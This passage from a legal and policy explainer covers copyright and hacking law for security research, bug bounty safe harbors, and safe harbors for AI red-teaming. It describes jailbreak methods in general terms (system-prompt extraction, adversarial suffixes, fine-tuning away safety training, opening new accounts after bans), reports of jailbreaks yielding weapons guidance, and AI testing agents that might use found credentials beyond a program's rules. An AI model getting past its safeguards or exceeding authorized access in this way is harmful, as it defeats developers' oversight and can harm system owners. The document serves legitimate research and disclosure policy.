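They asked for a new exemption because the existing one, like the Justice Department's policy, is written for security flaws, and a biased AI answer may not count as one. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* says that company disclosure policies also generally leave out flaws unrelated to security.

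The supporters described several things researchers do that might need protection. Researchers open new accounts after a provider bans them, sometimes with a different credit card or a colleague's login. They send more prompts than the provider's limits allow. They write jailbreak prompts, which get a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. They also fine-tune models, or train them further on their own data, which can weaken the developer's safety training.

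The head of the Justice Department's computer crime section wrote to the Copyright Office about the value of research into the trustworthiness and safety of AI systems. Senator Mark Warner sent a similar letter. The exemption had three sets of opponents. ACT, a trade group for app developers, complained that it had no clear limits. The two organizations that license the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs feared that it would reach any television or disc player with an AI feature. A coalition of copyright owners raised the most damaging objection. Its lawyer argued that if fear of breaking a service's terms was stopping projects, the Copyright Office could do nothing about it, because it cannot protect anyone from a contract.

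The Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, first narrowed the request to generative AI systems that providers run on their own computers, because nobody had given an example of the law hindering research on a downloaded model. She accepted that the research was valuable and likely noninfringing, and she sided with the researchers on all four fair use factors. She still recommended refusing the exemption, because she did not believe section 1201 was the obstacle to their research.

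### Techniques the Register did not consider circumvention

The Register's reasoning about particular techniques is the most useful part of the decision for anyone who tests models or uses them for security work.

**Accounts.** A login system is a classic access control, and hacking through it would be circumvention. But the researchers proposed to log in with valid credentials, even if the provider's terms forbade them to have an account. Most district courts that have considered the question have held that using a valid password without permission is not circumvention. The Register relied especially on *I.M.S. v. Berkshire*, a 2004 case in which a company got into a competitor's service with someone else's password. The judge dismissed the circumvention claim because the company had entered a working password rather than bypassing the password system.

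The hacking claim in *I.M.S.* survived. A banned AI researcher who opens a second account faces the same split between copyright law and hacking law. The Register would not call opening the account circumvention, but under the Justice Department's policy it is still unauthorized access if the ban was explicit.

Providers set rate limits, which cap the number of requests a user can send in a given period. The Register did not consider such a cap an access control, because it requires users to refrain from doing something rather than to supply something. Programs commonly deal with a cap by waiting longer after each error. She regarded this as closer to obeying the limit than evading it, and noted that OpenAI's own documentation explains how to do it. She was more cautious about switching between internet addresses because she had little evidence about it, but thought it was probably not circumvention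 either.

**Jailbreak prompts.** Providers restrict a model's output through training, filters and hidden instructions in each conversation. The Register of Copyrights found that none of these effectively controls access to a copyrighted work, because a nearly endless variety of ordinary prompts will get through without any special information or treatment. The line between permitted and forbidden prompts is also unclear. In one study she cited, OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing content even though the researchers did nothing to evade them. The system also processes a jailbreak prompt in the same way as any other. The prompt avoids the safeguard's purpose but does not disable or bypass the technology itself.

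She thought attacks that add a string of seemingly random characters to a prompt came closest to traditional circumvention, but she doubted that the string impaired the model's training any more than a cleverly worded question would.

Her comments on fine-tuning were brief. Safety training is unlikely to count as an access control, partly because people sometimes weaken it by accident while training a model for a harmless purpose.

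This reasoning doesn't depend on why someone writes a jailbreak prompt. The Register was considering research on bias and harmful output, but one of the studies before her also tested whether jailbreaks could make chatbots generate malware. A defender who rewords a request to get past a provider's cybersecurity filter is therefore probably not violating section 1201, although the provider can still close the account. Someone who strips the refusals from an open-weight model on their own computer has a stronger case, because they already have the whole model. But decrypting a model that a manufacturer has locked inside a phone looks like ordinary circumvention if the model is a copyrighted work, which no court has conclusively decided. The researcher would then need the security exemption.

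### Why the Register blamed providers' terms

To get an exemption, the supporters had to show that section 1201 was what kept people from doing the research. Their own evidence suggested that it was not. *Masterkey*, a paper on jailbreaking, limited its tests of Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because repeated attempts led to account suspensions. It did not mention any fear of copyright law. In another example, an artist showed that the image generator Midjourney would reproduce film stills. The company banned him repeatedly and kept his subscription fees, but he opened new accounts and finished the project, and there was no sign that it had threatened him with a section 1201 claim. The Register found no indication that any provider had used the section to deter this kind of research.

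The academics had cited a paper, partly their own work, which conceded that legal protection would not prevent account suspensions. The Register of Copyrights quoted that concession in response and concluded that the obstacle was the provider's control of a closed service. An exemption from section 1201 would not require Midjourney to reopen an account or refund a fee.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that the Register must consult, agreed with her about accounts and rate limits but still supported the exemption. Its main disagreement was about system prompts, the hidden instructions that developers give a model. The NTIA considered it circumvention to use a jailbreak to extract a system prompt that the developer had trained the model not to reveal. This is the best argument against the Register's view, because a system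 prompt is a text that somebody wrote and chose to keep hidden, which makes it much more like a locked work than a chatbot's answer is. The Register replied only that jailbreaking, as the supporters had described it, was unlikely to qualify as circumvention.

The NTIA also accepted the academics' claim that the threat of section 1201 deterred people, whatever happened to their accounts. It added that breaking a user agreement may carry a smaller penalty than a copyright claim. The Register wanted at least one example of a project that someone had abandoned because of the law. That was a demanding standard, since people seldom announce the research they decide not to do. But she doubted that the law applied at all, and in that case she reasonably argued that granting an unnecessary exemption could suggest that everyone outside it was breaking the law.

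As a fallback, the NTIA asked the Register to read the existing security exemption as covering some trustworthiness research, arguing that a biased answer can itself be a security flaw. She declined, partly because nobody had asked for that change through the proper process. The change would not have helped much anyway, because the existing exemption requires a lawfully acquired device or the operator's permission, and a researcher working against a provider's wishes has neither. The Register said she would have "significant reservations" about dropping that requirement for servers that researchers had no right to use. She mentioned the cost of running large numbers of AI queries and the effect on free services.

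The Librarian followed her recommendation in October 2024. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), Suzy Wilson, the Copyright Office's general counsel, said the decision was not a comment on the merits of the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201".

Some supporters of the refused exemption treated the outcome as a victory. Casey Ellis, founder of the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, told Alger (2024) that good-faith researchers could now use the techniques named in the recommendation "without fear of reprisal under DMCA". That overstates their protection, because an exemption would have bound the courts, while the Register's reading of the statute is only persuasive. She also qualified most of it with "unlikely" or "on this record". A provider could still sue and ask a judge to disagree with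 her, but the claim would be weak, and the defendant could quote the government's copyright experts in reply. Her reading probably protects most people who test chatbots nearly as well as the exemption would have.

### The 2027 cycle

The current exemptions run until October 2027. In a notice of October 28, 2026, summarized in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Register announced that she intends to recommend renewing all but one of them. The Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists good-faith security research among those up for renewal, so that exemption should continue in its current form until October 2030.

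Renewing the exemption has become fairly easy. A petitioner needs only a paragraph or two and a sworn statement that the facts and law behind the exemption have not materially changed. Anyone opposing renewal must offer new evidence, not just speculation, that the old record is no longer reliable.

Only the exemption for repairing medical devices met such opposition. Gayed (2026), in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, reports that Philips, the trade group AdvaMed and a coalition of entertainment companies objected, and that AdvaMed submitted sworn statements from device executives. Two months earlier, a federal appeals court had upheld the dismissal of the manufacturers' lawsuit against the same exemption. People who look for security flaws in medical devices rely on the security research exemption, so the dispute does not directly affect them, but it shows how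 a determined industry could attack their exemption in a future cycle.

The Copyright Office also received 25 petitions for new or expanded exemptions, which it grouped into ten classes. Gayed names classes on captioning, disc playback, tracking software on smart televisions, video games and repair. None of these is about testing AI systems, but Gayed does not list all ten, so another class could still cover AI research. Supporters of any new exemption must submit their evidence by December 7, 2026. Opponents have until February 22, 2027, and supporters can reply until March 22.

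In this cycle, the Association of American Publishers also raised the use of an existing exemption that lets researchers at nonprofit universities break digital locks on books and films to analyze large collections of them. The Copyright Office answered that the exemption allows these researchers to compile training data for AI models. The exemption does not help defenders at companies or anyone who wants to test a model somebody else built.

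The deadline for new petitions passed on August 24, 2026. If none of the ten classes covers AI research, supporters could not get an exemption through this process before October 2030. They would also need better evidence than in 2024: a specific lock, a copyrighted work behind it, and someone who would have lawfully broken the lock if not for section 1201.

### When unpacking malware counts as circumvention

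The malware analyst in job A has an older kind of copyright problem. Malware authors often "pack" their programs, compressing or encrypting the code so that security software will not recognize it. The program unpacks itself when it runs. To read the code, an analyst has to undo the packing, and AI models can now do much of that work.

A section 1201 claim first requires a copyrighted work. Malware probably qualifies, because copyright arises automatically when someone writes original code and American law makes no general exception for criminal works. Its author is very unlikely to sue, however. A more realistic claimant is a legitimate company whose software an attacker has altered or bundled with malware. Some criminals also protect their code with commercial anti-piracy products, and the makers of those products hold their own copyrights.

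Whether the analyst has circumvented anything depends on how they get at the code:

- Asking a model to explain code that anyone can open and read is not circumvention, even if the author made it deliberately confusing. Confusing code is hard to understand, but nothing restricts access to it.
- Reversing ordinary compression with a freely available program is probably not circumvention either. In a 2004 case about printer cartridges, a federal appeals court held that a measure does not control access to a program that people can already read by another route.
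- Letting the malware run in an isolated environment and copying the unpacked code from memory is harder to classify. The program has used its own key in the normal way, which resembles logging in with a valid password. A copyright owner would answer that the program unlocks itself so that people can run it, not so that they can read it, and that the analyst avoided the lock.
- Having a model recover an encryption key, or disable checks that stop people from inspecting the program, is the clearest case of circumvention. The statute expressly includes decrypting an encrypted work and deactivating a protective measure.

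Using a model does not change these categories. Section 1201 applies to acts, so an analyst who tells a model to break the encryption is in much the same legal position as one who breaks it by hand.

An analyst who does circumvent an access control may still qualify for the security research exemption, but the exemption covers investigating "a security flaw or vulnerability", and the analyst mainly wants to know what a malicious program does. Studying malware that got in through a software flaw is a natural part of investigating that flaw, but the argument is weaker if an employee simply opened an attachment. The analyst could argue that a program designed to steal passwords is a security problem on any sensible reading. A judge would probably be sympathetic, but the text does not guarantee protection.

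The exemption also requires either a lawfully acquired device or permission from the owner or operator of the computer on which the program runs. It sets no condition on how the analyst obtained the program, so malware that arrived uninvited is not excluded. An analyst who unpacks it on the employer's own machine easily meets the requirement. If a hosted model unpacks it on the provider's servers, the analyst probably has to rely on the provider's permission, and a provider whose terms prohibit handling malware has arguably not given it. Breaching those terms, which would otherwise lead only to the loss of an account, could then weaken a defense to a copyright claim. Unpacking the file locally and sending the model only the readable code is safer.

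The permanent exception in Section 1201(j) served academics badly but may suit this analyst. The employer owns the affected computers and has authorized the work, and the analyst uses the results to protect the employer. The exception also permits tools for such testing, which is useful if the model writes a custom unpacking program. The analyst's position weakens if they share the results widely, because a court would then have to consider that they did not use the results solely for the employer's security.

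Publishing the unpacking program is riskier than using it. If its main purpose is to defeat a commercial protection product, the product's maker could sue under the ban on tools, and the security research exemption would be no defense. The statute bans making such tools as well as distributing them. Read literally, this would stop researchers from writing the software they need to use the exemption. Congress can hardly have intended that, but the wording leaves room for the argument. A general-purpose AI model that can write unpacking programs is much less exposed, since it has many other uses and its developer does not sell it for defeating copy protection. A company that trained a model specifically to strip copy protection and advertised it that way could not rely on either point.

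## Safe harbors in bug bounty programs

A company can protect researchers without waiting for Congress or the Copyright Office by publishing permission to test its systems and promising not to sue anyone who follows the rules. Companies usually put this safe harbor in the terms of a bug bounty or in a vulnerability disclosure policy, which explains how to report flaws and what testing is allowed but often offers no payment.

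### How a safe harbor clause works

The permission is the most important part of the clause because an owner who gives it before a test removes an element that a prosecutor or plaintiff must prove under the CFAA. State hacking laws mostly depend on permission too, so a clause can help where the Justice Department's charging policy does not apply. GitHub's clause names California's hacking statute as well as the federal act.

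A promise not to sue protects researchers less than explicit authorization does. It works roughly like a contract that the researcher accepts by testing within the rules. If the company sues anyway, the researcher can ask the court to enforce the promise, but the promise doesn't bind prosecutors. diostatus (2026), an audit of disclosure policies at 100 American companies, found in June 2026 that Walmart promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow its policy but never expressly authorizes the testing. A researcher facing charges could reasonably argue that the promise implies permission, but explicit authorization would make that argument unnecessary.

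Permission also matters under section 1201. GitHub waives any claim over bypassing the locks that protect the applications in its bounty program. A company can waive such claims only for its own code, not for software it licenses from another firm.

Many websites' terms of use forbid visitors to probe for weaknesses, so a well-drafted clause also suspends any terms that conflict with the invitation to test. Finally, the company usually promises to tell others that it permitted the work. The company's statement may be the researcher's best evidence if an outsider sues or a prosecutor brings charges.

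### How the standard wording developed

Early bounties offered money but little legal protection. Netscape started one of the first in 1995, for flaws in a test version of its browser. People could test the browser on their own computers, so they didn't need permission to access Netscape's computers. Around 2010, Google and then Facebook began paying for flaws in their websites. This increased the legal risk, because researchers now had to attack the companies' computers.

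In spring 2016, the Defense Department ran Hack the Pentagon, the federal government's first bug bounty. About 1,400 people registered to test a few public websites for less than a month. They found 138 valid flaws, and the department paid them about $75,000. That November, it published a standing policy that allowed anyone to test its public websites and report what they found, but it did not pay for these reports.

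In July 2017, the Justice Department's computer crime lawyers published a framework for vulnerability disclosure programs. It recommended that organizations describe the conduct they permit, state that this conduct is authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), and promise not to pursue accidental violations made in good faith.

A month later, the Chinese drone maker DJI announced a bounty of up to $30,000 before publishing detailed rules. Kevin Finisterre, an American researcher, asked whether its servers were included and, by his account, DJI eventually said they were. He reported that DJI's developers had left keys to its cloud storage in public code on GitHub, and that the company's servers exposed customers' flight logs and identity documents. DJI offered him the top reward, then sent an agreement that he thought restricted his speech and gave him no protection. A letter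 that mentioned the CFAA followed. Finisterre turned down the money and published his account in November 2017. DJI replied that its terms were meant to protect confidential data, and called him a hacker who had entered a server without permission. Because DJI had no published terms defining what he was allowed to do, Finisterre had to negotiate for protection after he had already given the company evidence of his access.

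Amit Elazari, a legal scholar who studied bounty terms, found that many programs left participants exposed in this way and campaigned for standard wording. In 2018 Elazari and Bugcrowd launched disclose.io, which publishes a free template. An organization that adopts the template declares that research under its policy is authorized under hacking and anti-circumvention laws. The organization also suspends conflicting site terms and agrees not to start or support legal action over accidental, good-faith violations. With shared wording, researchers don't have to interpret a different clause for every company.

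Fewer than ten federal civilian agencies had vulnerability disclosure policies while officials were drafting an order to require them, according to PubKGroup, a trade news service. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued the order, Binding Operational Directive 20-01, in September 2020. It requires each civilian agency to publish a policy and to commit not to pursue people who make a good-faith effort to follow it. Defense Daily's *CISA Estimates Millions Of Dollars Saved Due To Cyber Vulnerability Disclosure Program* reports that a shared reporting platform for these agencies produced more than 1,300 valid reports in its first two years, and that agencies had fixed 85% of the flaws.

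HackerOne launched its Gold Standard Safe Harbor in November 2022, six months after the Justice Department issued its charging policy (HackerOne, 2022). Both use the same definition of good-faith security research, so a researcher can plan a test around one standard. The January 2026 revision kept the definition, but new programs now get the safe harbor clause by default and must contact HackerOne to opt out.

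Older programs still have to opt in to the Gold Standard safe harbor. In May, 171 of the 590 programs visible to one researcher's account (29%) had adopted it, according to pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), a survey of how well program rules suit AI testing tools. Some of the others probably have their own safe harbor wording, so the share offering any protection is probably higher.

Agencies in four countries issued the latest official guidance on July 15, 2026. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) includes a sample clause in which a company authorizes research and promises not to pursue legal action and to make the authorization known. The clause covers less than the Gold Standard because it neither suspends a site's terms nor mentions bypassing technical locks. The agencies advised companies to adapt it with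 their own lawyers.

They are bolder on scope and want companies to permit testing as widely as possible, since attackers don't limit themselves to a list of approved internet addresses. Following their advice against blanket non-disclosure agreements would have addressed one of Finisterre's complaints.

### What the Gold Standard covers

Under HackerOne's *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement*, a company protects research carried out with a "good faith effort to comply with our program guidelines". The word "effort" leaves room for honest mistakes, so a tester has a good argument for protection after misreading an ambiguous list of servers, but not after failing to read the list at all.

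The guidelines still determine which systems researchers may test, and adopting the clause doesn't add any. Only 56 of the programs in the pwnkit audit declared an open scope. In the rest, a researcher who follows a flaw from a listed website to the same company's unlisted payroll server may lose the protection.

The company's promise also lasts only "while this program is active". In the audit, 135 programs had paused submissions. It is unclear whether a paused program still counts as active, so a researcher should ask the company before testing, as the clause instructs for anything the guidelines leave open.

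A company that adopts the Gold Standard states that it cannot authorize testing on other parties' infrastructure, such as a cloud supplier's servers. The large cloud suppliers publish separate rules that let customers test much of what they rent, so a tester has to check both.

It is less clear how safe harbors apply to data that a researcher sees by accident. The Gold Standard doesn't mention it, so the researcher has to rely on the program's guidelines and on having designed the test to avoid harm. The disclose.io template is more practical. Under it, researchers should take only the minimum data needed to demonstrate a flaw, and should stop and report as soon as they encounter personal data. IBM's policy excludes testing that "compromises or exfiltrates data". A strict reading could exclude a researcher who confirms a flaw by opening one customer's record, because the record has then left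 IBM's system.

IBM also states that good-faith research under its policy is not a data breach. This reassures researchers about what IBM itself will allege, but privacy regulators can decide for themselves, and the customer whose record the researcher opened never agreed to the policy.

### When permission comes after the access

Uber tried to use its bug bounty program to authorize a data theft after the fact. In 2016 hackers entered the company's private GitHub account, found keys to its cloud storage and downloaded the names and driver's license numbers of about 600,000 people. Joseph Sullivan, the chief security officer, and his colleagues tracked them down. Uber paid them $100,000 through the bounty program, and they signed a non-disclosure agreement that described the theft as vulnerability research. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating a similar breach at Uber, but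 nobody at the company told the agency about the new one. A jury later convicted Sullivan of obstructing that investigation and of misprision, the crime of concealing a felony.

Sullivan argued on appeal that the agreement had retroactively authorized the access, which would have left no felony to conceal. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (McKeown, 2025). Because the CFAA punishes a person who "accesses" a computer without authorization, the court looked at whether the hackers had permission when they got in. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to review the case on June 29 (*Order List*, 2026). The ruling remains binding on federal courts in the western states, though a refusal to review is not an endorsement.

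The decision helps honest researchers in one respect. The judges pointed out that if permission could change retroactively, a company could withdraw it from someone who had tested in good faith the day before. They also worried that thieves would hold data for ransom and demand that the victim rewrite its bounty rules to excuse them.

It also affects how companies should draft their terms. Some programs have protected researchers only if they accept the rules when submitting a report. HackerOne advises against this because it leaves the earlier testing in doubt. That doubt is serious after *Sullivan*, because permission that begins with the report cannot authorize the access that came before it. A company can still give up its own civil claims afterward. DJI could have done so for Finisterre, but if his access had been a crime, an agreement between them would not have changed that.

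The main legal theory behind safe harbors is that a bounty program can authorize access in advance, and the judges expressly left that question open. The theory is still strong, because an owner can plainly authorize a hired tester by contract, and it's hard to see why a written invitation to the public should count for less. Disputes are more likely to be about whether a researcher met the invitation's conditions. According to Courthouse News, Judge Margaret McKeown observed at oral argument that Uber's hackers had not qualified for its program because they used a prohibited cloud key.

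### When the client may not control the target

The two Coalfire testers jailed in Iowa in 2019 had advance permission from the state courts, which may not have had the power to give it. The Associated Press (2019) reported that the $75,000 contract named the Dallas County Courthouse and described physical tests, although the state said it had not hired the firm to force its way into buildings.

The testers recall in their *Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (De Mercurio and Wynn, 2026) that six officers checked their authorization and told them they were free to go. The sheriff then arrived and sent them to jail. Reason's *Brickbat* (2026) reports that he claimed that he controlled the courthouse and that only he could approve such work.

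A law firm hired by the state courts found the language of the testing contract ambiguous and said it was unclear whether the courts could authorize entry beyond courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers, according to the Associated Press (2019). The Iowa Supreme Court responded by banning physical break-ins and after-hours entry by testers. It also required a lawyer to review testing contracts and the court administrator to consult sheriffs before approving them.

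The county settled the testers' lawsuit for $600,000 in January 2026. De Mercurio and Wynn said the settlement confirmed that their work was authorized. It supports their account, but it is not a court ruling and leaves unresolved who could authorize the test.

In *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (Diaz, 2026), their lawyer also criticized the state courts, the testers' client, for hiring lawyers and distancing themselves from the two men, which added to the impression that the men were guilty. A promise to make the authorization known is meant to prevent this. At the state courts' building, where the courts' authority was clearer, a trooper had checked the testers' authorization and let them continue.

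A tester in job B can face the same problem without entering a building. For instance, a parent company may order a test of a subsidiary's network even though the subsidiary or an outside contractor runs the machines. The safest course is to get written approval from everyone who controls a target, and the phone number of someone who will answer during the test.

### Whether permission to test covers an AI agent

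Neither the Gold Standard nor the July 2026 guidance mentions AI agents. Permission that doesn't specify tools probably covers AI agents, because testers have used automated scanners for decades and an owner who invites an attack has no reason to expect a person to type every command. NextJenSecurity's *Accepted Practices for Good-Faith Security Research* (2026), a guide for researchers, applies the same principles to AI as to any other tool. It also warns that automation, especially with an untested tool, may seem at odds with minimizing harm.

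The greater danger is that the agent breaks the program's rules. CISA and its partners suggest that companies prohibit copying or changing data, brute-forcing passwords, and repeatedly accessing a system. An agent told only to "find a way in" may do all of these within minutes. If it finds a cloud key in source code, the obvious next step is to try the key, which is how the Uber hackers reached the company's data. The guidance would limit exploitation to the minimum needed to confirm a flaw, so the tester should have the agent stop and ask before it uses any credential it finds.

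Another suggested prohibition, on sharing access with others, creates a problem specific to hosted models, because the agent sends data from the client's network to the AI provider's computers. A client could reasonably object that the tester has shared its confidential data, even if nobody at the provider looks at it. Running an open-weight model on the tester's own hardware avoids that objection.

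The consequences of breaking a rule depend on what the agent did. If a program bans automated tools and the agent only reads pages open to everyone, the tester has probably broken a contract but not the CFAA, as the *hiQ* ruling suggests. If the agent uses an exploit to get past a login, however, only the program's permission makes the access lawful, so a condition on that permission matters much more. A tester who set sensible limits that the agent then broke could still claim a good-faith effort to comply, but this would be difficult for a tester who set none.

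A hired tester has an advantage over a bounty hunter, who can only read the published rules and ask questions. The tester can negotiate a contract that names the AI agent, lists the actions that need a human's approval, and identifies the AI provider that will receive the client's data.

### Bounty rules on AI-written reports

Some bounty programs have written rules about AI to deal with bad reports rather than unauthorized access. In May 2025 the open-source project behind curl, a widely used data transfer tool, began asking people whether they had used AI to find a flaw or write it up. It also said it would immediately ban anyone who submitted what it judged to be worthless AI-generated text. It ended its cash bounty in January 2026, largely because of such reports. These rules don't affect authorization, since anyone can download curl and test it on their own computer.

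Good reports can also overwhelm a program. In September 2026, Intel removed rewards of up to $100,000 from its bounty program and declined to explain why. Cimpanu (2026), in *Intel ends paid bug bounties*, suspects that the large number of flaws found with AI will give other companies an excuse to do the same.

Researchers can keep their legal protection even if they lose the reward, because a safe harbor clause works the same way in an unpaid program. About half of the programs that pwnkit counted pay nothing. But a company that receives too many reports may also narrow its program's scope or close the program, which would end its permission for new tests. Under the reasoning in *Sullivan*, the company could not withdraw permission for tests that researchers had already run.

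## Safe harbors for people who test AI models

Bug bounties usually exclude the problems that AI testers look for. A company may pay for a way into another customer's account but not for a prompt that makes its chatbot explain how to build a bomb. In July 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems in their systems. Eight months later, 23 researchers argued that the companies' terms discouraged this work and proposed a safe harbor for it.

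### What the researchers found in 2024

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection, Midjourney and Cohere. Most of these companies prohibited jailbreaks and other attempts to get around a model's safeguards, whatever the purpose. Several ran bug bounties with safe harbors, but only for conventional security flaws. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Such a clause leaves researchers with little protection, because the company that might sue them also decides whether the safe harbor applies.

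The researchers knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research, with Midjourney doing so most often. The researchers withheld most of the details to protect the people involved, so outsiders cannot tell how many accounts were suspended or what those users had typed. They described only the case of Reid Southen, one of the paper's authors and the artist whose Midjourney bans later came before the Copyright Office. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to have any process for appealing a suspension.

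The paper also describes how the authors and their colleagues thought these rules had changed their field. Some researchers chose milder attacks than they would have liked, or showed their results only to close contacts. Many studied Meta's Llama 2 because they could run it on their own computers, where no company could cut them off. The authors acknowledged that these impressions came only from people who had gone ahead with their research, not from anyone who had given up. The Register of Copyrights later found the same gap in the evidence for an AI exemption.

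### The two promises they asked for

Under the first promise, a legal safe harbor, a company would not sue or threaten anyone who does good-faith research and follows the company's disclosure rules. Most of the wording comes from existing safe harbors for security research, but this promise would cover any flaw in a model, including every kind of output that the company's usage policy forbids. The company would also no longer be the sole judge of good faith, so a researcher could defend the work in court.

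A company's promise of safe harbor would not bind prosecutors, and in some places generating certain images is a crime, even to test whether a model will produce them.

A legal safe harbor also would not stop a company from closing a researcher's account, which is the more likely penalty. Longpre and colleagues therefore asked for a second promise, which they called a technical safe harbor. A company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research, and independent reviewers would help decide who gets access or gets it back.

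They suggested two ways to do this. In the first, a university or nonprofit would approve researchers in advance, give them access through its account, and answer for any misuse traced to that account. The University of Michigan had already played a similar role for researchers who wanted data from Meta's social networks. In the second, the company could suspend an account but would have to explain why, offer an appeal (preferably to independent reviewers), and restore the account if the research turned out to be genuine.

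Researchers would also have to limit their tests to the systems a company had listed, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Anyone who came across personal data would have to stop, report it and delete their copies.

### Whether a safe harbor would protect criminals

One objection to safe harbors is that anyone can claim to be a researcher. A terrorist who wants instructions for a chemical weapon may type the same words as a tester who wants to know whether a model will provide them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak AI models so that they can design explosives and plan attacks.

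Longpre and colleagues replied that protection would depend on what people did, not on what they called themselves. Someone who broke the law or ignored the disclosure rules would have no protection when a company or court examined the case afterward. This is a good answer for lawsuits, because a company can wait to learn the facts before it sues, and the threat of a suit for breach of contract deters few terrorists.

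Reviewing a user's conduct afterward works less well for decisions about accounts, because finding bad faith a month later is too late if the user already has the instructions. The proposal acknowledges that telling researchers from criminals is the main difficulty. Approval in advance would help, but it favors people at well-known institutions, and the proposal warns that companies might choose only a few partners.

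Companies also need to stop misuse quickly, and they are under growing pressure to do so. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, within days of its launch because of an alleged jailbreak for cyberattacks. A company that has been through this is unlikely to leave a suspicious account open while a committee reviews it. The appeals version of the proposal lets the company block the account at once, so the risk of misuse is a weak argument against this modest demand. A researcher might still lose weeks of work, but would at least learn why the account was blocked and have a chance of getting it back.

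### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google allow now

Two of the companies changed their rules fairly quickly. After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to research on model vulnerabilities and some academic research on model safety, although the limits remained unclear. Anthropic later began paying for "universal" jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards for many kinds of harmful request. But in February 2025, six of the people who wrote the proposal concluded in a brief for Stanford HAI that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. They urged governments to require safe harbors if companies would not adopt them voluntarily.

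By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete way to report a jailbreak, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Both run bounties for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A researcher must apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Participants in Anthropic's program need its express consent to disclose any jailbreak, even one it has already fixed, and OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers and findings. A researcher whose jailbreak also works on a competitor's model may not be free to warn that competitor.

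Anthropic is much more open about cyber jailbreaks than about weapons jailbreaks. After the Fable 5 shutdown, it opened an unpaid program for reporting jailbreaks that get that model to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish the findings after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to government pressure, since weapons jailbreaks are at least as dangerous and Anthropic still handles them in secret. Their explanation is plausible, but the case for secrecy is also stronger for weapons jailbreaks than for cyber ones.

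OpenAI and Anthropic have other arrangements for outside researchers. *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* (Johnson, 2026) describes OpenAI's network of approved red teamers, who work on tests that OpenAI commissions. Some of these red teamers work as little as five to ten hours a year. Researchers can apply separately for access to study safety and misuse. Anthropic's general disclosure policy defines good-faith research as testing done for the "sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability, and testers may do only the minimum needed to prove that it exists. This policy suits someone who finds a security flaw in Anthropic's website better than someone who sends a model thousands of forbidden prompts to see how often it complies.

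Google excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure program. It argues that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines, and directs users to the feedback tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools, which let them flag a bad answer but not explain the method that produced it. They also dispute Google's reasoning, because some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples.

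Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many of the developers. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. xAI sent only an automatic reply. Gleave and Barton-Cooper suggest that some companies may ignore such reports because a written record of a known danger could later help someone sue them, though they have no direct evidence of that motive.

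Finding a jailbreak usually means breaking the company's usage policy many times, and an invitation to report jailbreaks doesn't by itself protect the account used to find them. Before starting, a researcher should look for a safe harbor, a written promise that covers the testing as well as the report.

### HackerOne's AI safe harbor

HackerOne's January 2026 template for such a promise, the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, defines good-faith AI research as accessing or using an AI system to test, evaluate, investigate or correct a "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". The researcher must plan the work to avoid harm and use the results primarily to make that system or its users safer.

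The phrase "unintended outcome" covers biased and dangerous answers, which the Justice Department's definition may not. HackerOne also left out the word "solely", which the EFF had criticized in that definition.

A company that adopts the template declares this research authorized and makes three promises:

- It lifts any terms of service that would interfere with the research, "on a limited basis".
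- It will not sue the researcher or report them, even for bypassing the technical measures that protect the system.
- If someone else sues, it will confirm that the work was good-faith research, provided that the researcher asks and the company has the information.

These promises apply only to research that the tester reports to the company while its program is active. A tester who finds nothing wrong and files no report, or who goes straight to a journalist, would have to rely on the general statement that good-faith research is authorized.

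The template covers roughly the legal half of the 2024 proposal. Waiving the terms of service removes the usual reason for a ban, but an automated system might still block the account, and HackerOne does not require companies to offer an appeal or an independent review. In *Safe Harbor*, a guide to its templates, HackerOne advises organizations not to decide alone whether research was in good faith, and not to withdraw protection afterward. That is an improvement on the discretion that Meta and Anthropic claimed in 2024, but the template's promise does not include this advice.

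HackerOne's examples of conduct that may fall outside the definition include withholding findings until the company pays, causing unnecessary damage, taking sensitive data, and copying an AI system to build a competing product.

A company also cannot authorize research on anyone else's AI system. This could affect many adopters, because businesses often build their chatbots on models they rent from an AI developer. A bank, for example, could permit tests of its chatbot's instructions and the customer records the chatbot can reach. But if a tester's prompts also broke the developer's usage policy, the developer could still object.

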